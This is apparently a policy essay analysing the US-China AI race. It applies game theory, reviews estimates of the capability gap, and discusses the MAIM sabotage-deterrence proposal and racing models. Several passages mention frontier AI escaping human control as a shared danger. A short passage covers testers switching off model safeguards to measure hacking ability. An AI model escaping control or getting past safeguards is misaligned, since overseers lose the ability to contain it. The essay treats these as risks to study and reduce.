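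Researchers disagree about which game describes a race to build AI that matches or exceeds humans at most tasks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. When the benefits of being first exceed the perceived dangers of rushing, both tend to rush. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the dangers are great enough to make the race a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) ranks the outcomes the same way. Much of this disagreement is about the size of the danger, which cannot be settled by mathematics.

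### Babic and Wong's case for the stag hunt

Babic and Wong, who teach philosophy at the University of Hong Kong, also reach the stag hunt, but they start from the kind of good that AI is. A race, in their account, is a contest for something rivalrous, meaning that the two sides cannot both enjoy it, and non-excludable, meaning that neither can easily keep the other from using it. AI models are excludable, since OpenAI can shut out Chinese users and did so. They are also not strictly rivalrous, because anyone can download and run DeepSeek's open models without leaving fewer for others. Babic and Wong say that some economists call a contest over goods of this kind a stag hunt.

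This part of the argument is weak because a stag hunt is usually defined by how the players rank the outcomes, and a good can be non-rivalrous without settling that ranking. Both countries could run the same hacking model at once, yet each might value it mainly if the other didn't have it.

Babic and Wong make a better argument about mistakes. They warn that a breakdown in communication could lead one side to overestimate the threat from the other and set off an escalating crisis. Avoiding such a crisis is part of their "stag", and the ranking does fit this part, since a country gains little by cheating on an arrangement that keeps it out of an accidental war. The other part, commercial development that benefits both publics, is harder to fit because a government may welcome its own growth and still worry about what its rival will do with a larger share. Babic and Wong treat AI competition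 as one game, but each issue may have its own ranking.

### The relative-gains debate

Political scientists argued over that worry for years. In the 1980s, scholars such as Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane used the prisoner's dilemma to explain how states could cooperate without a world government. They assumed that each state looked at its own payoff and that cheating was the main obstacle to cooperation.

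Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, objected that they had left out relative gains, or what a state gains compared with its rival. He drew on Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist (a scholar who explains world politics mainly by states' search for security). Waltz had written that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?" because if a deal splits its benefits two to one, the state with the larger share may use the surplus to damage or destroy the other. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists" because they all fear that others will pull ahead, even if they don't want to be ahead themselves. On this view, a state may turn down a deal that would make it much richer, even if it fully trusts the other side to honor the deal.

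Grieco gave examples from friendly countries. He cited studies suggesting that plans for European monetary union broke down in the 1970s because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining too much. He also noted that states can compensate the side that gains less. Sweden, for example, helped draw Norway into talks on a Nordic economic union by offering most of the money for a development bank. Some of Grieco's opponents accepted a narrower version of his argument. Charles Lipson, for instance, expected states to worry about relative gains only in security relationships, but even this version applies to AI because AI is a security matter.

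Grieco also wrote the idea as a formula: a state's satisfaction equals its own payoff minus a coefficient times its rival's lead. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that the formula did not match Grieco's own words. Suppose a deal brings one state 25 and its partner 60. Grieco's text suggests that the first state should refuse, because its partner gains 35 more. With a coefficient of 0.7, however, the formula gives 25 − (0.7 × 35) = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state accepts. Lieshout also objected that Grieco had ignored what happens without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. This objection matters for AI because the alternative to an agreement may be an accident that harms both countries.

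In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Snidal accepted that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two rivals but argued that realists had exaggerated the effect. The effect is much weaker if the game, before anyone compares gains, is something other than a prisoner's dilemma, so it is important to know whether a given AI issue is a stag hunt to begin with. It also weakens when there are more than two competitors, but that helps little in AI, where two countries are far ahead of the rest.

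Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face, without assuming a desire to be ahead. The states in his model want only to do well themselves. They can cooperate when fighting would be too damaging to be worthwhile. If the losses would be small enough to make fighting tempting, cooperation breaks down, because a state that gains more now can use that advantage to attack later. Powell's account seems the most useful of the three for AI, because it suggests looking at whether a country with better models could use its lead to coerce the other before the other caught up.

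### A worked example

A small game shows how these ideas fit together. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such payoffs for the United States and China. Two governments each choose whether to cooperate on an AI rule or defect:

- If both cooperate, each gets 4.
- If one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.
- If both defect, each gets 2.

Now suppose each government values an outcome at its own payoff minus k times its rival's payoff. When k is 0, it ignores the rival's payoff. When k is 1, a gain for the rival cancels out an equal gain of its own. Lieshout proposed the same valuation in different notation. Grieco's formula ranks outcomes the same way but scales the coefficient differently, so a coefficient of one third in his version corresponds to a k of one quarter here.

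If both governments cooperate, each values the result at 4 − 4k. If only one cooperates, the defector values the result at 3, because its rival gets 0 and there is nothing to subtract, and the cooperator values it at −3k. If both defect, each values the result at 2 − 2k.

| k | Both cooperate | Defect alone | Both defect | Cooperate alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Stag hunt |
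| 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.75 | Borderline |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.75 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | −2.25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | Zero-sum |

Mutual cooperation is stable as long as neither government would rather defect alone, which requires 4 − 4k ≥ 3, or k ≤ 1/4. When k is between 1/4 and 1, each government does better by defecting whatever its rival does, but both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At k = 1, the two valuations add up to zero in every outcome. Mutual cooperation is then worth no more than mutual defection, so the governments have nothing to negotiate.

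Even a government with a k of 0.9, which dislikes its rival's gains almost as much as it values its own, is therefore in a positive-sum game, although a single round would end as badly as if the game were zero-sum.

Cooperation can fail even when k is below 1/4, because mutual defection is also stable there. When k is 0, a government should cooperate only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. Stronger rivalry raises the required chance, to 78% when k is 0.1 and 100% when k is 1/4.

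The limit is 1/4 because a lone defector gets 3, only slightly less than the 4 from mutual cooperation. If a lone defector got 2, perhaps because cheating made a shared accident more likely, cooperation would be stable up to k = 1/2. The result depends on how much weight the rival's gains receive and how tempting it is to cheat, which is one reason a table of payoffs cannot settle the argument between Grieco and his critics. As *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) observes, a realist can always convert the absolute gains in such a table into relative ones.

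### When the game repeats

No court can hold governments to their promises, and Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, traces failed cooperation to this problem. But governments rarely deal with each other only once, and the prospect of future dealings can partly substitute for a court.

Suppose the governments play the same game again and again, under the rule that one defection ends cooperation for good. Let w be the weight each puts on the next round compared with the present one. It reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A government that always cooperates values its future at (4 − 4k) / (1 − w). One that defects gets 3 now and the value of mutual defection from then on, which comes to 3 + w(2 − 2k) / (1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when

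w ≥ (4k − 1) / (1 + 2k)

At k = 0.5 the required weight is 0.5, and at k = 0.75 it is 0.8. At k = 1 it reaches 1, which would mean caring about every future round as much as the present one, with no chance that dealings ever end. Cooperation therefore takes more patience as rivalry grows, but repetition can sustain it unless the game is fully zero-sum.

The formula also shows why detecting cheating quickly matters. A round lasts as long as a defector can go unpunished. A government that discounts the future by 2% a month gives a payoff one month away a weight of 0.98, and a payoff one year away a weight of about 0.78. With k at 0.75, it would keep an agreement if its rival would notice a breach within a month, but break it if detection took a year.

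In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find something similar in a more realistic model. Two AI firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research improves at a fixed rate. If either firm gets too far ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. Restraint is harder to sustain when new abilities stay hidden until a firm releases its AI model, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

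Permanent punishment is probably harsher than governments would want. A false alarm would end cooperation just as a real breach would, and AI incidents are easy to misread. A milder rule, such as suspending cooperation for a year, would make it easier to recover from mistakes but would deter cheating less. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation under either rule. If each government expects the other to defect in every round, neither gains by being the first to cooperate.

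### Four acts, four answers

Cooperation on AI can mean many different acts, and whether it is zero-sum or positive-sum depends on the act. One government can do some of these alone. If an act brings the government a benefit a and its rival a benefit b, it is worth doing whenever a is greater than k times b, where k is how heavily the government counts its rival's gain as its own loss.

Warning a rival of an incident passes this test fairly easily. If a warning is worth 3 to the sender and 4 to the receiver, the sender benefits as long as k is below 0.75. This holds even if the rival never warns it in return, so a warning can be worthwhile without the trust that a stag hunt requires. But a warning that gave away enough exploitable detail could fail the test, because the sender would gain less from it.

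Selling an advanced chip is a harder case. The sale is positive-sum in money, since otherwise the buyer and seller would not agree to it. But the buyer also gets computing power it can use for weapons research or a rival frontier model, and when chips are scarce, each one installed in Shanghai leaves one fewer for a data centre in Texas. If a sale is worth 1 to the United States and 2 to China, Washington should refuse once k exceeds 0.5. A government with a k of 0.6 would therefore be consistent in sending the warning and blocking the chip. Babic and Wong think American critics of chip sales undercount the seller's benefits, which include cheaper electronics for households and the leverage that comes from foreign dependence on American technology. The critics put more weight on what China could do with the chips.

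*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing how AI systems behave in strategic situations, classifies adopting safe practices as a stag hunt. That fits an exchange of safety tests between the two governments if the benefit comes from comparing results, since a government that withholds its own results has nothing to compare. But if one government could learn everything it wanted by taking the other's methods, its best choice would be to keep its own secret, and the exchange would become a prisoner's dilemma. Negotiators can influence which game they are in. If the governments traded one method at a time and ran each on both countries' models before trading the next, neither would gain much by leaving early.

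A mutual slowdown is the most demanding act, and whether it is positive-sum depends heavily on the risk of disaster. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. Each round on its own is therefore a deadlock. Over the whole race, each player gets 59 if both develop safely, or 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster if both develop unsafely. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13%, both players would be better off developing safely, even though unsafe development still yields more in every round.

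Fudenberg and Koh also find that the equilibria depend on the level of danger. When danger is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. At middling levels both are possible, so the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. When danger is high, restraint is still an equilibrium, but the simple strategy of always racing no longer is.

A state's willingness to pause also depends on whether it is ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races is more likely to reach superintelligence first, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. If two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about who would win, the model's formulas make a mutual pause stable once each state considers a catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The game is then a stag hunt. Above about 8.9 times, each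 state would pause even if its rival raced. But if one state is far enough ahead to win four times out of five when both make the same choice, the leader needs almost no fear of catastrophe to join a mutual pause, while the state behind needs to consider catastrophe about 3.1 times as bad as a safe victory is good. This fits Beijing's suspicion that a limit on frontier models would freeze the American lead, and suggests that China would be harder to persuade than the US.

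A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, offers a simpler threshold. In its model, nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence. If one side builds it, that side either wins or destroys everyone. If destruction is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse than neither side building once the risk of destruction exceeds 10%. The post shows that this threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, which removes a common argument for racing.

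But that result assumes that each side values only its own payoff. Suppose instead that each government has a k of 0.5, and that losing is as bad as winning is good. Winning is now worth more, because the rival's loss counts as a gain, and destruction seems less bad, because the rival suffers it too. The threshold rises from 10% to 25%. Two presidents who agree about the technology and both put the risk at 15% could therefore disagree about whether to accept a pause if their values of k differ.

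## The argument that only one side can win

Many American officials and analysts think the United States should treat most Chinese gains in AI as American losses. In the terms of the worked example, they are arguing for a high k. Their case has four parts:

1. The country that leads in advanced AI gains a large and lasting military and economic advantage.
2. The United States can keep its lead.
3. Talks and shared rules would cost the leader more than the follower, through leaked know-how, delay or one-sided compliance.
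4. Cooperation beyond a thin channel, such as a warning line, is therefore a loss for the United States.

### A large and lasting advantage

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, predicted that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compared the contest to the space race. But a country can win a space race without gaining much power over the loser, so the comparison does not explain why a lead in AI would last.

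In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected that models smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, those countries might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

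Suppose American developers are eight months ahead when their models start to make AI research five times faster. Over the next eight months, they would make as much progress as they would have made in 40 months at the old pace. Chinese developers would then reach the point where the Americans sped up, and would speed up too. They would still be eight months behind, but the gap in ability would be five times as large as before.

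Hacking tests give some evidence that a lead of months can matter militarily. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a new model from China's Moonshot AI, in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. One test gave each model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most capable models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, and Kimi K3 managed none. In another test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so the test is weak evidence of how they would perform against a well-guarded target.

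It is harder to show that the advantage lasts. According to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has varied between four and 14 months, but so far it has not steadily widened.

The economic gains do not all go to the leader either. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that a cheap DeepSeek model had become the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The model had processed about 85 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in 30 days. That figure measures volume on one platform, not profit, but it shows a follower winning customers. Asia Times reported that Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a conference in June that the real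 winners would be the firms that use AI in factories.

The claim of a lasting advantage therefore depends heavily on AI speeding up its own development, and the record since 2023 is not enough to tell whether that will happen. Even if it does, Powell's question of whether the leader could use its extra months to coerce the follower remains open. Trying to coerce China would be very dangerous because it has nuclear weapons.

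### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates from 2026 put the leading Chinese models between a few weeks and about eight months behind American ones. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, published the most detailed estimate in May. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, produced another, which NDTV reported. The researcher Nathan Lambert gave his in the newsletter Interconnects after the release of Kimi K3. Other estimates express the gap as a percentage, including Stanford's, reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

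| Who made the estimate | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Index of many tests, since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models on a common set of tests | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Chinese open-weight models and the best closed models | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, July 2026 | Judgement after Kimi K3 | Perhaps 3–5 months, down from 6–9 |
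| Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, in China Daily, October 2026 | Judgement | 2–3 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily, October 2026 | Model performance | About 3%, down from 9% in May |
| Stanford, in The Next Web, data to March 2026 | Model performance | 2.7% |

CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, its chance of answering correctly is

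p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The chance is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal, and it rises as ability increases. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard tests) to give each model an ability score. It then looked for an older American model with a score similar to DeepSeek V4 Pro's and found OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

In practice, the eight-month gap meant that GPT-5.5, then the strongest American model in the comparison, would solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance. That estimate comes from their scores on CAISI's scale, where an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800.

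The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models only two months older. CAISI also found little difference on one mathematics contest, where V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but a test can hardly measure the gap when both scores are so close to perfect. V4 Pro scored 44% on a private programming test and 32% on a hacking test, while GPT-5.5 scored 78% and 71%. CAISI is an American government office and has some interest in finding an American lead, but it committed to its list of tests in advance, which made it harder to choose only those that favored American models.

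A similar disagreement arose over Kimi K3 two months later. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted his view that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China was six to eight months behind. On one general index, Kimi K3 trailed only the two newest American models. Yet the British and American testers found it far behind on hacking, the ability that most worries both governments.

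Percentages are a poor way to describe the lead because they depend on where the scale starts. Stanford's 2.7% apparently refers to the 39-point lead on a ranking of users' preferences, which implies scores of around 1,450. If the ranking's designers had started every model 1,000 points higher, the same lead would be 1.6%, though users would prefer the American model just as often.

These estimates suggest that American models are ahead, probably by several months and by more in hacking than in general use, but that the lead is shrinking. They mostly compare released models, so they miss abilities that American or Chinese developers are holding back.

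### Whether the lead can last

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, estimated that much tighter export controls could extend the US lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He gave the estimate in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which he wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May summit. He also wrote that models were doubling in capability every four months. If that pace continued, an eight-month lead would mean a fourfold advantage and a 24-month lead a 64-fold one.

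His main evidence is computing power. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* on the May summit, McGuire said Chinese AI chips were about one eighth as good as American ones and that China made about one tenth as many. Together, those figures give the United States roughly 80 times as much new computing power. Chinese companies partly make up the difference with American chips, including ones they rent abroad. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. This fits McGuire's argument, although neither forecast has been tested yet.

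But the gap narrowed while the United States was spending far more. Stanford counted $285.9 billion of private American investment in AI and $12.4 billion of Chinese, a ratio of 23 to one. These figures leave out much of the Chinese state's spending, but even so, money alone does not seem to preserve a lead. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) do not think this fully explains the narrowing and also point to more efficient methods.

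Chinese chips will also improve. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites analysts who give the United States 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power. Harding uses this forecast to argue against selling China more advanced chips. The forecast also implies that withholding the chips gains the United States time, and that it should have a plan for using that time.

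### What talks would cost the leader

McGuire doubts that Beijing would negotiate about safety in good faith. He believes it sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up, and he cites the Chinese delegation's focus on chip controls at the Geneva talks. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy for Biden, said at the May briefing that China had not taken those talks seriously enough. But he added that Mythos had changed how everyone thinks about the technology, and that "maybe this time can be different".

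Know-how certainly leaks. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on American models' answers. At another briefing by the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire explained that this distillation is so valuable because a company can query a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of times and reproduce much of a very expensive training process at almost no cost. He noted that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This suggests distillation, but only weakly, because a model can also pick up another's name from text on the public internet.

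However, distillation, chip smuggling and the hiring of engineers all happen outside the negotiations, so cancelling the talks would stop none of them. Talks would add to these leaks only if American officials shared something valuable, such as a hacking test built on an unpatched flaw. Washington can largely avoid that danger by controlling what its delegation discloses.

Delay is a more serious drawback. After Kimi K3 topped a ranking of programming ability, the AI investor and White House adviser David Sacks warned that the United States could lose the race and argued for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Suppose a shared rule required three months of safety testing before any release. The American lead would stay roughly the same if both countries obeyed, but if only American companies did, they could lose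 three months of an eight-month lead.

Even that may overstate the loss. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish the progress Chinese developers make with their own chips, people and data from the progress they derive from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other means. If Chinese developers derive much of their progress from American models, slower American releases would slow them down too. The current gap therefore does not show how large the gap would be during an American slowdown. Tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is comparatively easy to fix.

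Amodei's position shows that a person can worry about China's progress and still accept some delay. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still pressing for tighter export controls in July 2026. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If every American developer did the same and Chinese developers did not slow down, six weeks would shorten an eight-month lead by about a fifth. Amodei has kept his view of chips but become more willing to give up part of the lead for safety.

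A shared rule would hurt the United States most if American companies obeyed it and Chinese companies ignored it. But in at least one area, that imbalance already exists without any agreement. The public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against misuse for hacking, which the British and American testers had to switch off to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A shared rule requiring such safeguards would make Chinese companies do what American companies already do. If Beijing ignored the rule, American companies would be no worse off than they are now.

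### Beijing's version of the argument

Chinese commentators suspect that Washington wants talks in order to hold China back. In a July commentary quoted by Asia Times, the Communist Party newspaper Global Times argued that the United States no longer expected to defeat China in one blow and was now trying to prolong the contest and keep its advantage for as long as possible. The magazine *Beijing Cultural Review* made a similar argument in the introduction to its translation of an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI. The introduction, republished by Huxiu, said that such "threats" are ultimately used to lobby the American state to suppress China.

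Bessent gave these suspicions some support during the Beijing summit. He told CNBC that he did not think there would be any AI talks if China were ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the guardrails and "then roll those out to the world". On the same trip he called America "the undisputed leader in the world" on AI, according to Semafor. An official in Beijing could reasonably read these remarks as a plan to set permanent rules while the United States still leads.

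Bessent's claim differs from the full zero-sum argument because he thinks the lead, though vital, is what makes talks possible. The history of arms control only partly supports him. Washington and Moscow signed their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. A state that is behind may want to talk because it fears the leader, but Beijing's worry that an agreement could freeze the American lead gives it a reason not to.

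The American and Chinese suspicions also conflict. McGuire fears that talks would help China catch up, while Global Times suspects that the United States wants to keep China from catching up. In a strictly zero-sum contest, the same rule cannot disadvantage both countries. Each side could be right about a different rule, since an exchange of technical secrets might favour China and a cap on the size of new models might favour the United States. But if both wrongly think the same rule would disadvantage them, they will reject something that would have helped them both.

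### A thin channel and maximum pressure

The American sceptics accept some cooperation. In *The Trump–Xi Summit*, another Heritage paper, Harding and Smith (2026) accept limited cooperation that advances American interests, but list any easing of chip controls among the outcomes to avoid. Harding wants officials to be sceptical of guardrails that nobody can verify or enforce. McGuire would allow a dialogue if it dealt only with safety and excluded export controls.

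McGuire also concedes that neither country wants a terrorist to make a biological weapon with AI, and that dealing with such dangers will eventually require cooperation. On that view, the relationship is a mixed-motive game. He disagrees with supporters of broader talks largely about timing. He would first apply "maximum pressure", meaning export controls with no loopholes, until the American lead was so large that Beijing feared American AI more than it feared limits. China would then have reason to accept an agreement, and would keep it for fear of detection and punishment.

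This plan has two problems. The first is that a far stronger United States might see little reason to accept limits itself, and China would have little left to offer in return. The second is McGuire's own historical example. He says that American and Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that a hotline and a partial test ban followed within a year. But the United States had been far ahead in nuclear weapons throughout the 1950s, so by his account it took a terrifying shock to get an agreement, even with that lead. McGuire rightly calls waiting for such a shock in AI a gamble, but his example gives little support for pressure as the alternative.

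Waiting also leaves Americans exposed to Chinese AI. Brookings' *Why should America negotiate with China?* argues that the United States has no credible way to seal itself off from the effects of what China does. In one of ten attempts, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network, and the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone could run it. Criminals could use such a model to attack a small American hospital even though better American models exist. America's lead would protect the hospital only if somebody first used a better model to find and repair the flaws in its systems.

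Rivalry is therefore a good reason to expect little cooperation in some areas, but not in others. A government that worries about relative gains has good reason not to share the methods it uses to train its best models, but much less reason to refuse a rule on safeguards for models that criminals in any country can download.

### Stability through threats of sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposed that states could deter a rival's rush to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, wrote the paper and named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

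Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the first premise of the zero-sum case. If one state built and controlled superintelligence, its rivals would be at its mercy. If it lost control, they might all die. Either way, a rival that saw the project coming would have strong reason to stop it. The rival could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the building. Knowing this, neither government would try to race so far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest making the threat safer by setting out these steps clearly in advance and building data centres away from cities.

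The plan has an advantage over a treaty because neither government has to trust the other's promises. But each has to know what the other is building, and critics have focused on this weakness. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argued that intelligence agencies could miss an important advance or mistake harmless work for a dangerous project. Satellite photographs can't show a new training method, for example. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfect information. A government can still be deterred if it thinks its rival might notice what it is building.

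How much a government trying to win the AI race has to fear from sabotage depends on how likely a rival is to notice its project in time and stop it. If the rival would notice 70% of such projects in time and successfully sabotage 70% of those, it would stop only 49% of attempts. A government that expected victory to bring lasting dominance might accept those odds.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a government would strike first, on uncertain evidence, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone. The target might retaliate, so a plan meant to prevent disaster could start a war. The country that was behind would feel the most pressure to strike when the leader was pulling away, which is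 the situation McGuire's maximum pressure is meant to create.

Deterrence of this kind would also require the two governments to communicate. Both would have to know which projects would provoke an attack, and each would need some way to tell sabotage from an accident. If an American training run failed because of a software fault, Washington might blame Beijing, and the two governments would need a reliable way to talk before Washington retaliated.

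## The argument that both sides gain from cooperation

Supporters of cooperation think the common interest goes well beyond telling accidents from attacks. They accept that the United States and China will keep competing for customers, chips and military power, but argue that some joint measures would leave both countries safer. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some AI harms would hit both countries.
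2. Neither country can prevent those harms alone.
3. Some joint measures reduce the harms without strengthening the rival.
4. The other side fears the same harms enough to do its part.

### Harms that would reach both countries

Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the two sides had narrowed their possible agenda to three dangers. These were frontier models failing or escaping control, autonomous weapons acting in ways nobody intended, and terrorists or criminals using open models for large attacks.

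Misuse is the easiest of these to recognise as a shared problem. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, notes Bessent's warning that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Attackers able to do that could also target banks in Shanghai. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, describe a biological case in which someone fine-tunes a language model on biochemistry, uses it to invent a pathogen, and releases the pathogen. The epidemic would spread regardless of which country's model was used.

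An accidental war would also hurt both countries. *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao's paper from Tsinghua's CISS, warns that officials may mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, and that the speed of these systems leaves less time to check. The risk of losing control of AI is harder to assess because researchers disagree about how likely it is, but neither country would be safe if a system more capable than either army escaped human control.

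A harm can affect both countries but hurt one much more. Suppose a wave of AI-assisted hacking did 10 units of damage to the United States and 2 to China. A Chinese official who counted half of every American loss as a Chinese gain (a k of 0.5) would value the result at −2 + (0.5 × 10) = 3, and would have no reason to help prevent it. If the hacking did 10 units of damage to each country, the official would value it at −5. The first premise is therefore strongest for epidemics, accidental war and loss of control, and weaker for crimes that fall mostly on one country.

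### How racing adds to the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple model to show how competition itself can make a disaster more likely. Many later researchers have built on this model.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions when µ is small.

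Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then it has only made a disaster more likely, at an average cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

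s = µ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability or everyone's. For two teams and a µ of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
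| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk of disaster in every row, while adding teams usually increases it. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, the chance of disaster is 80%, which is troubling for a contest among many companies.

The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a rival close behind takes few precautions. Armstrong and colleagues call such knowledge an information hazard. The finding gives governments little reason to keep their models' abilities secret from each other, because developers cannot go back to knowing nothing about their own models, and in the other two rows openness is safer once enmity has fallen to 0.5.

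Enmity in this model, e, also depends on how bad a disaster would be. An e of 1 means losing the race is as bad as a disaster, while an e of 0.5 puts losing halfway between a disaster and a win. A government that became more afraid of disaster would therefore have a lower e even if it disliked its rival as much as before, so convincing evidence of danger could make a race safer.

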